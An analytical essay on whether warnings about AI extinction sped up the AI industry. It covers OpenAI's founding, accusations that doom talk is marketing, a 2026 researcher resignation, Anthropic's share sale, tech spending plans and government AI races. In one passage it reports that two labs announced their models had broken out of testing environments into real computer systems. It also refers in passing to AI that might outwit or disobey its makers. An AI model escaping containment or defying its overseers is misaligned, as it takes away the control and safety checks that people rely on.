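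Altman also had a motive for the tweet, since Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's harshest critics and the tweet portrayed him as partly responsible for the company. Torres thinks Altman was "partly trolling" but basically right. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had tweeted that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. If he was right, any influence on Altman's decision must have come through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people.

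Landau-Taylor goes further and accuses the movement's leaders of knowing this might happen. In 2013 he asked two of them, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute, why they thought a campaign to raise awareness of AGI would help, when it might inspire people to build it. He recalls that both already knew the argument and agreed it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse, and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the risks.

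If his memory is accurate, the founding of OpenAI two years later was a risk these leaders had accepted. But he published his recollection twelve years after the conversations, and DeepMind was already three years old when they took place. He also admits that events did not quite match the prediction. He and others had imagined safety researchers rushing to build AGI before a foreign project did, as in the space race, but the race that followed was between American companies seeking profit.

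Torres makes a broader case. They list people who have warned about AGI and also helped to build or fund it, and argue that "if not for the doomers", there probably would be no AGI race today. One reason Torres gives is that many doomers expect somebody to build AGI and conclude it might as well be them. Altman's 2015 email is good evidence for this part of the argument, since he reasoned in almost exactly that way.

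Some of the people on the list invested money, some founded companies and some organised conferences, and the essay counts all of this against the doomer movement. The list shows how much the people who feared AI overlapped with the people who built it, but not how many of the builders would have stayed away if they had felt no fear. Several, including Legg and Sutskever, had strong scientific reasons to work on AI anyway.

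Some people close to the movement take the charge seriously. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, passed on the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI may have been among the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI. Berger wasn't sure Nielsen was right but said the movement had not grappled with the idea enough. Landau-Taylor reports that leading doomers have since said they regret their part in launching these companies.

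### How Yudkowsky and others have replied

Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI did enormous harm, writing that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else its founders did with their lives matters in comparison. But he blames the founders. He says people concerned about AI had begun to cooperate, and Musk wrecked this by setting up a rival to DeepMind.

If so, the warnings of 2014 and 2015 were having the intended effect until Musk drew the wrong conclusion from them. This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's intentions, but a weaker answer to the claim that his warnings had bad effects, because Musk could hardly have started a company to counter a danger he had never heard of. Yudkowsky, like Altman, has a reputation to protect, and we can't check from the emails how well people were cooperating before OpenAI.

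Others in the movement defend the outcome. They had expected AGI to come from a financial firm or a large technology company that cared little about safety, and they think founders who at least understand the danger are better. This view has some support, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, while no leaders of Meta did.

On this view, the warnings may have helped to create the companies, but having careful founders is worth some extra speed. That depends on whether the founders stay careful once they have competitors, and OpenAI's example is not encouraging. In 2015, Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. By 2022, the company was rushing out ChatGPT, partly for fear of a rival. ChatGPT was hardly a threat to humanity, but the decision shows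 how much competition had come to determine how fast the company moved.

### A new company is not always a faster field

Alarm could have created OpenAI without speeding up AI, because a new company might mostly employ people who would have done similar research elsewhere. Altman planned to recruit the best existing researchers, and Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. If he had stayed, Google would have benefited from his work.

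OpenAI was also small for its first few years. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that the company had 55 employees and 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's researchers concluded that year that they would need billions of dollars to build AGI.

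Donors who feared AI paid for OpenAI's start, but commercial investors paid for most of what made it fast. Musk gave at least $38 million (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*), and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million. Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion, about 190 times those two sums combined, after its executives had seen what language models could do.

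The early money could still have been decisive, because without it OpenAI might not have existed for Microsoft to invest in. OpenAI also put pressure on its rivals from the beginning. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people. By the end of 2016, Musk thought making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, partly because its "sense of urgency is not as high".

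Musk's fear of DeepMind was therefore a reason to speed up OpenAI as well as to start it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage, and that its lead would keep growing. Anyone who believes this and distrusts the leader will want to catch up. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned that OpenAI could also speed up the company it feared. If it published its research but could not seriously compete, he wrote, it might be "making things worse" by giving Google advances to copy for free.

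The clearest contribution to the speed of the whole field came later, from technical work by people who worried about AI. The blogger henryaj gives two examples in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent a method of training models with human feedback. They meant it as a safety technique, but it turned out to be essential for making language models into useful assistants. Amodei also pushed OpenAI to train a much larger language model, and wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a supercomputer Microsoft was building for the company. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work or preferred to scale up more gradually.

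These examples are more damaging to the safety movement than the founding stories, because the work involved made AI more capable and easier to sell. They also have less to do with warnings. Amodei was arguing for the quickest route to AGI, and the feedback method would have been just as useful to OpenAI if its inventors had never spoken in public about extinction. Fear may explain why these researchers were working on these problems at OpenAI, but it cannot explain why the methods worked. henryaj concedes that "perhaps all this would have happened anyway".

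Warnings could also have sped up the field by attracting people who, unlike Sutskever or Legg, would otherwise have chosen different careers. Torres cites a New York Times report that effective altruists' insistent talk about AI's dangers inspired many young people to work on the subject, and that many of the major AI companies and safety research organisations had believers on their staff. According to Landau-Taylor, the movement's leaders openly supported this until 2022, and from 2015 they invited the heads of AI companies to recruit at their conferences. Neither critic estimates how many recruits there were, or how many built more capable models and how many worked on safety.

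## Do extinction warnings work as advertising for AI?

Most outsiders who warned about AI had no AI to sell. OpenAI had AI to sell once it began releasing models, and critics soon suspected it of using warnings to promote them.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent prose, but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to write fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions over the next nine months and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the delay was useful practice for handling more dangerous systems. Others called it a publicity stunt, because withholding the model as too dangerous got it far more press than an ordinary release would have.

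Misuse of GPT-2 was a much smaller danger than human extinction, but later disputes have followed the same pattern. Withholding the model was cautious and also made it sound powerful, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more to OpenAI. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in the company that July is what we might expect if the warning had worked as advertising, but Kevin Scott's email to his colleagues that year points to another reason: rivals had built language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate.

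### Criti-hype

Critics can also promote a technology by accident. Lee Vinsel, a Virginia Tech professor who studies technology and society, described how this happens in a 2021 essay and called it criti-hype. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype."

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion recognition software, which its sellers say can detect what people feel. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places very accurately. In saying so, he accepted the sellers' claim that the software works and drew attention away from harms that don't depend on accuracy, such as an employer rejecting a job applicant because of a false reading. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) quotes a related phrase, "wishful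 worries", for problems that would be nice to have compared with the "actual agonies of the present".

Vinsel's definition is about critics, but people now apply the word to sellers too. In Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which discusses his essay, the presenter says people tell you tales of technological ruin "when they're selling something." This changes the accusation, because a company that frightens people about its own product may be doing so deliberately, whereas a senator who repeats a company's boast has made a mistake.

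Calling a warning criti-hype also assumes that the technology is weaker than people think, since a warning about something that works isn't hype. Anyone who applies the term to an extinction warning therefore needs a separate argument that AI can't do what the warning describes.

By 2023 critics were making the accusation against OpenAI directly. The journalist Brian Merchant wrote that a company selling "the fearsome power that your service promises" need not worry about scaring off customers, according to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. Techdirt compares this with the earlier alarm about disinformation on Facebook. If the firm Cambridge Analytica had swung the 2016 American election with targeted messages, Facebook's advertising must have been extraordinarily persuasive, which is what Facebook wanted advertisers to think.

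Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a milder version of the argument in Undark after the extinction statement came out. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincerely worried, but he argued that "doomsaying is great marketing." He reasoned that people who hear AI could end humanity may also start to fear that their business will fall behind without it, and that governments might likewise fear China getting ahead.

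### The alarm of September 2026

The dispute returned on a much larger scale when Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that they had 169 million views by 13 September. That was about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar post received when he left OpenAI in 2024.

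Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that studies how to keep AI under human control, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building AI. Within a week, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all joined calls for a slowdown.

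OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made the critics suspicious. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect telling people how important their own work is. The technology critic Paris Marx argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI and coming disaster generate press and impress potential investors. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is real. Serazio joined the debate with an essay in Fortune a few weeks later.

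Others blame the industry's influence over public debate more than its need for money. The science writer Philip Ball thinks AI companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build machines nobody else can understand. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he suggests that the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves.

### Three claims about the warnings

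The charge that extinction warnings are a sales pitch combines three claims: executives intend the warnings as advertising, the warnings work as advertising, and the warnings are false. Any of these could be true without the others. Coxon could be sincere and still make Anthropic's shares more attractive. A company could plan a frightening campaign that deterred investors, and an executive could cynically play up a danger that later turned out to be real.

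The critics' claims differ. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he thinks they are wrong about AI. Serazio takes no position on what they intend and accepts that the risk may be real, so he relies almost entirely on the claim about effects. Marx's headline comes closest to alleging intent, since it says the industry wants people to believe in the end of the world so that it can enrich itself.

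Only the claim about effects matters directly to whether alarm sped up AI. A warning that brings in billions of dollars of investment speeds up AI whether or not it is sincere. But people on both sides have argued mostly about motives.

### Do executives mean the warnings as advertising?

At least one company has used fear of AI in an advertisement. In July 2026 Anthropic showed a television commercial during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. It opens with a burning house. Later a voice asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions." Altman wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire, according to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026).

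In the commercial, Anthropic promotes its character more than the power of its models, and asks viewers to trust it because it shares their worries. This could help Anthropic a good deal without speeding up AI much, because a customer it persuades may simply switch from ChatGPT to Claude.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei also explained that he had said little about the benefits of AI because he wanted to "maximize leverage" by concentrating on risks, and because AI companies that talk about amazing benefits "can come off like propagandists". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats this as a way for Amodei to exempt himself from criticism of AI hype before hyping AI himself. The passage shows that he thought about how his choice of subject would affect Anthropic's image. But he could want people to believe him without wanting them to think his product is powerful, and a sincere person would also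 want to be believed.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that companies like Anthropic regularly warn of danger "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars." This timing is weak evidence that the warnings work as advertising, because a company that issues warnings all year and raises money every few months will always raise money soon after a warning.

Some people who gave warnings had something to lose. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, which might gain if the warning made all AI companies look more valuable, but that motive seems unlikely because he attacked OpenAI in the same posts. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics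 first accused him of warning about AI for commercial reasons. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) concludes from this that the accusation "falls flat", which is too strong, because a person can have mixed motives and Musk later started an AI company. Speakers can also benefit from the attention. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observes that talk of an AI apocalypse kept Musk and Bankman-Fried in the news as futurist gurus, although it accepts that they may have believed what they said.

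In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely took a different approach in The Obsolete Newsletter. If talk of extinction helps to sell AI, he reasoned, the people with the most to gain from selling AI should talk about it most. He therefore looked at what the heads of the largest technology companies had said, and found that most of them dismiss the idea or avoid it:

- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast."
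- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AI was "no different than how microwaves work."

Huang's example is especially significant because Nvidia's market value rose by about 700% in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Zuckerberg feared that Musk's warnings would make lawmakers think companies like Facebook were going to do harm, so he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down. Exceptions included Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who signed the extinction statement, and Sundar Pichai of Google, who said in 2023 that humanity might eventually lose control of AI.

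Lovely also noticed that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had become more optimistic about AI as their companies grew. In June 2015, before OpenAI launched, Altman said that AI would most likely destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. By November 2023 he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine.

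One reader of Lovely's article thought Altman's record also fit someone who talked up the danger while OpenAI needed money and staff, then played it down once the company had a product and more to fear from regulators. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened at least once, and thought OpenAI had probably gained more than any other company from the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. OpenAI's early emails fit that guess, since Altman and Musk discussed the danger in private too. Altman also tried to keep ChatGPT's user numbers quiet in its first weeks, which someone interested only in publicity would be unlikely to do.

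The cheerful trend had ended by September 2026, when Altman and Amodei were again talking about grave danger just as both were preparing to sell shares. Neither simple theory explains this well. A need for money might explain the timing, but so might the models' behavior. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems.

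Other industries have usually hidden the harm they do. The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", and compares Anthropic to a carmaker that announces its trucks may burst into flames but keeps selling them because its competitors are less careful. A reader commenting on Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, replied that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal them. Those companies would surely have warned the public if doing so were good for sales.

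The comparison is imperfect because much of AI's danger comes from the abilities customers would pay for. A truck that catches fire is a worse truck, and the warming that oil causes doesn't make it a better fuel. But an AI that could design a bioweapon could probably design drugs, and one that could outwit its makers could probably do most office jobs. So an AI company might gain from a warning that would ruin a carmaker. The warnings also describe a defect, though, because an AI that won't obey its owner is of little use to a buyer.

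### What motives can't tell us

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, respond to the charge that these warnings are marketing. They argue that chief executives may well exploit talk of danger, but that whether such talk is profitable has no bearing on how very intelligent machines would behave. They add that academics with nothing to sell were giving these warnings years before today's companies existed. They also say that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against scaling AI up.

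This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the danger is imaginary because the people warning of it have something to sell. It doesn't answer the claim that warnings attract investment, which the book doesn't really address. An academic with nothing to sell can do as much as a chief executive to make AI sound powerful. Bristow and colleagues point out that well-meaning researchers who talk about extinction may unintentionally promote companies' interests.

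Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their warnings. If they do, they should stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for profit. His argument leaves out a position many executives say they hold, that the danger is real but stopping alone would only let someone worse take the lead. That position may be self-serving or mistaken, but someone who holds it can sincerely warn about AI and keep building it. Seymour makes the same point when he writes that for these companies "the risk is the justification".

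To show that the warnings are false, critics need arguments about AI itself, and some have offered them. Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He thinks the warnings exploit a confusion between describing a model as though it had goals and the model actually having them. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, said there is currently no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk. But at the same briefing, described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Nuria Oliver said that today's tools are already dangerous because they can behave in ways nobody foresaw. If she is right, it may not matter much whether a model has goals in Seymour's sense, because people could lose control of one that only acts as if it does.

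Neither the size of the audience nor the speaker's motives are a good guide to whether a claim is true. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's posts spread so far partly because Americans had already turned against data centres. He also cites the availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

Blix and Glimmer oppose much of what technology companies are doing with AI, but in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* they worry that calling doomerism advertising, or calling AI a bubble or a scam, is a "dangerously inadequate" way to understand AI.

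### Do the warnings bring in money?

Bristow and colleagues list four ways talk of existential risk could help AI companies: it makes their products sound sophisticated, gives them influence over regulation, makes their jobs seem important to recruits, and encourages investment by suggesting that AI will be extremely powerful. But in the same paper, they also list whether companies benefit from such talk as a question on which people fundamentally disagree.

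Only some of these benefits would speed up AI. More investment and recruits would, at least if they didn't come at the expense of other AI companies, but influence over regulation might slow it down. Some critics suspect that large companies want licences and safety rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. If that worked, it would help OpenAI at consumers' expense, but it would also leave fewer competitors, which in the contest model means less total spending.

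*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) likewise says that alarmism can provide a rationale for more corporate investment. It may well do so, but the warning adds to investment only if the company would have spent less without it, and a company can usually find several rationales for something it already wants to do. Governments matter as an audience too, and Marcus thinks that claims about AI's power made an impression on American officials.

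*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and proposes a simpler explanation: ChatGPT made people more interested in generative AI and more willing to invest in it, and the faster development that followed made others more worried about extinction. That fits 2022 and 2023, when the main corporate decisions came before the warnings. It fits 2026 less well, because by then warnings and investment had been growing side by side for years, long enough to affect each other.

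### Share prices and experiments

A study of share prices could in principle separate the two. It would check whether AI companies' shares did better or worse than the rest of the market in the days after a warning, much as Eisfeldt and colleagues did for the release of ChatGPT. The three most prominent warnings are all poor material for this:

- The pause letter came out during a run of product launches.
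- The extinction statement came out within a week of Nvidia's startling sales forecast.
- Coxon posted on the day that OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Live Science dates to 8 September in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). An investor who bought AI shares the next morning could have been reacting to either.

Ordinary movements in share prices make the problem worse. Suppose that a chipmaker's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3%, and that a warning raises its share price by 1%. Nobody could distinguish the effect of one warning from normal daily movement. With n separate warnings, the uncertainty in the average falls to 3%/√n. The usual standard is roughly that the effect should be twice as large as the uncertainty, which would require 36 warnings, none of them overlapping with other big news. Studying many companies together would reduce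 this number, but only to a limited extent, because AI shares tend to rise and fall together. One study of AI shares used 29 releases of frontier models over about two years, but there have been far fewer warnings as prominent as the extinction statement.

Lennard (2026) mentions in passing, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that AI shares fell during the September alarm. If the warnings had worked as advertising to investors, we would expect shares to have risen. But a few days of falling prices can have many causes, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shares yet. Investors may also have thought both that AI had become more valuable and that governments had become more likely to restrict it, and the price would show only the net result. A warning could therefore make people more impressed by AI and still cause its shares to fall.

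An experiment would avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers could describe a new model's abilities to two groups of investors, add a warning about extinction for one group, and ask both how much they would invest. Without the group that gets no warning, researchers might credit the warning for investment that was really a response to the model's abilities. A similar experiment could test whether warnings make people more willing to use AI.

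Opinion polls can't replace such experiments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. These answers suggest that years of warnings have not made the public fond of the industry, but the poll didn't compare people who had heard the warnings with people who hadn't.

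Serazio's study of more than 70 television commercials for AI is slightly more relevant. It found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies evidently think many customers are drawn more to help with their work than to technology powerful enough to end civilisation. Investors may be different, since they are paying for what AI might become. But people who say warnings bring in investment are still relying on inference, as are people who say they don't.

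### Spending plans before and after the alarm

If the September alarm strongly affected companies' willingness to build, the effect might show in their spending plans. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft updated theirs in July and again in late October, about seven weeks after Coxon's posts. The figures come from Platformonomics.

| Company | Planned capex for 2026, as of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|
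| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

The midpoint of the total fell by $2.5 billion, or about 0.3%. Microsoft cut its figure because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, and Meta raised only the bottom of its range, so even this small change had little to do with alarm.

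The comparison rules out a sudden panic or a sudden rush in 2026, but little else. The four companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, leaving at most $225 billion of the year's planned spending to change. Most of that would have been hard to change because companies order chips and start buildings long before they pay for them. Besides its $924 billion of purchase commitments, Alphabet had committed to $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Even if a board had changed its mind about AI in September, it could have cancelled very little by December and would have struggled to find much more to buy.

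Plans for 2027 are better evidence, since the companies have more time to change them. In October Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" next year, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. This suggests that the alarm didn't deter them, but not that it encouraged them, because their spending had been growing rapidly for more than two years. The four companies had already added at least $80 billion to their plans for 2026 between January and July, before Coxon resigned.

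Fitzgerald, who compiles these figures, also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results. For the third quarter of 2026, the count was zero for both Amazon and Alphabet, even though the whole industry had spent weeks arguing about superintelligence and both companies had to defend enormous spending to their shareholders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked about a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and a cloud business that could grow by more than 40% a year. If the two companies thought fear of AI impressed investors, this was an obvious time to use it.

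### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 tested the market for a company whose own staff had said that its products might kill everyone. Anthropic had warned in a filing that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline quoted in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*

A warning in such a filing is poor evidence of a sales pitch, because it would appear there whether Anthropic hoped it would impress investors or feared it would put them off. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves out something important. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its researchers had discussed extinction in public, so its lawyers would have been reckless to omit the risk.

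Anthropic went public on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's resignation. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. One of the most widely read warnings ever given about AI, which Anthropic's chief executive mostly endorsed, did not prevent the largest IPO on record.

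It is much harder to say whether the warning helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Coxon had stayed in his job. Anthropic had fast-growing revenue and some of the best models in the world, and investors had been trying to put money into AI companies for years.

The price was also unstable. It had fallen below $83 within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but by 4 December it was about 45% above $83. If the price can move that far in about two weeks, even a substantial effect from the warnings would be impossible to pick out. Buyers all paid the same $83, whether the talk of existential risk impressed them or they discounted it or never thought about it.

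## Did alarm about AI push governments to compete?

Governments were already competing over AI when ChatGPT came out. China's national AI plan dates from July 2017, and the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The warnings of 2023 can't have started the competition, although they may have intensified it.

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. It cited economic growth and international rivalry, noting that other major powers had already made AI a priority. The victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, may also have contributed. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie two months before the plan appeared. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called these victories China's Sputnik moment. If he is right, alarm about AI influenced the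 plan at most indirectly, by helping DeepMind get its early funding.

American fears of losing an AI race to China began the same year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked for five times as much military spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon increased its budget request for AI from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It made the 2024 request in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter.

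The Commerce Department justified the 2022 export controls by saying that China might use advanced chips for purposes such as developing weapons, speeding up military decisions and abusing human rights. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned about a different danger, but at least one of the people behind the controls knew that danger well. In a report cited by Transformer, WIRED traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the White House's science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He later became head of the RAND Corporation, which advises the government on security. Landau-Taylor reports that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for work on AI governance in 2023.

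So people who feared AI helped shape American policy towards China. But the controls were meant to slow Chinese AI, and in the contest model, raising one rival's costs lowers total spending. If the controls sped up AI, they probably did so by convincing officials in both countries that they were in a race.

### The reasons governments gave

The table gives the main reasons that governments and companies offered in public for their biggest steps after ChatGPT.

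| Date | Step | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | China's leaders call for attention to AGI | Development, along with preventing risks |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit | Danger from AI, along with its benefits |
| November 2024 | A US commission proposes a national AGI programme | A rival's progress |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | American leadership, jobs and national security |
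| February 2025 | The European Commission announces InvestAI | Economic gain and catching up with rivals |
| May 2025 | Saudi Arabia launches the AI company Humain | Economic gain |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon issues a new AI strategy | Military lead over rivals |

Danger from AI was a main reason for only two of these steps. Bletchley was about making AI safer, not building it, and China's leaders mentioned risks as something to prevent while developing AI, not as a reason to develop it.

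China responded to ChatGPT by both encouraging and controlling AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, which includes the Communist Party's most senior leaders, called for attention to both developing AGI and preventing risks. In July regulators issued rules for generative AI services. The Politburo may not have meant AGI in the usual English sense. Transformer points out that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that matches people at everything.

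Stargate was a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump announced it at the White House the day after he took office, but the money was private. Stargate is therefore better evidence about companies than governments, though the announcement shows that Trump wanted the public to associate him with the project.

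Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she hoped to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. She rejected the idea that Europe had joined the race too late. Gulf governments mainly want income that doesn't depend on oil. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

Governments do not always give their real reasons in public, and an official who privately feared superintelligence might still prefer to talk about jobs. But if alarm had been a strong motive for governments to build AI, we would expect at least some of them to have given it as a reason, as Musk did in OpenAI's early emails.

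### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The clearest effect of the 2023 warnings on governments was that they tried to make AI safer. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models.

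Britain's institute grew out of a programme originally meant to help the country compete. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt its own large AI models. In June it put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently written in the Financial Times that the race to "God-like AI" should slow down. By November the taskforce was mainly testing other developers' models for dangers, and it became the safety institute. In this case alarm seems to have shifted money from building AI to checking it, the reverse of what the critics describe.

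Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that taskforces like this one direct attention and resources to hypothetical systems while existing ones are already harming people. That may be a good reason to object to them, but it isn't evidence that they sped up AI development.

The cooperation weakened within two years. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American and British governments declined to sign the final declaration, and Vice President JD Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name that month, and in June the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name and added "innovation".

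The record from 2023 to 2025 doesn't fit well with the idea that alarm makes governments want to build AI. Sunak's government took the warnings seriously and set up an institute to test AI, while Trump's largely dismissed them and pressed companies to build faster.

### How a warning of extinction can become an argument for racing

Alarm could still have influenced officials who never mentioned it, because an argument for racing can share most of its premises with a warning of extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares experts who expect extinction with those who expect one country to dominate the world. Many in both groups agree that AI will soon automate AI research, and they largely agree that the result will be superintelligence.

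According to the case for dominance, a small lead would then grow until nobody could catch up. The leader could use its AI to develop new weapons and defences, and might eventually disarm a nuclear power at little cost. People who expect dominance think the owner will be able to control such a system, while people who expect extinction think nobody will. An official who accepts everything in the warning except the loss of control therefore has a strong reason to race.

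Some of these ideas did reach the Biden administration. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, many American policymakers came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom had used that phrase in *Superintelligence*, which he wrote largely as a warning. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China.

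This is better evidence for the critics than anything in the public announcements. Officials used the vocabulary of people who warned about AI to explain why America had to stay ahead. But Biden's main policy towards Chinese AI, restricting chips, began before ChatGPT, so the new ideas may have strengthened a policy officials would have kept anyway.

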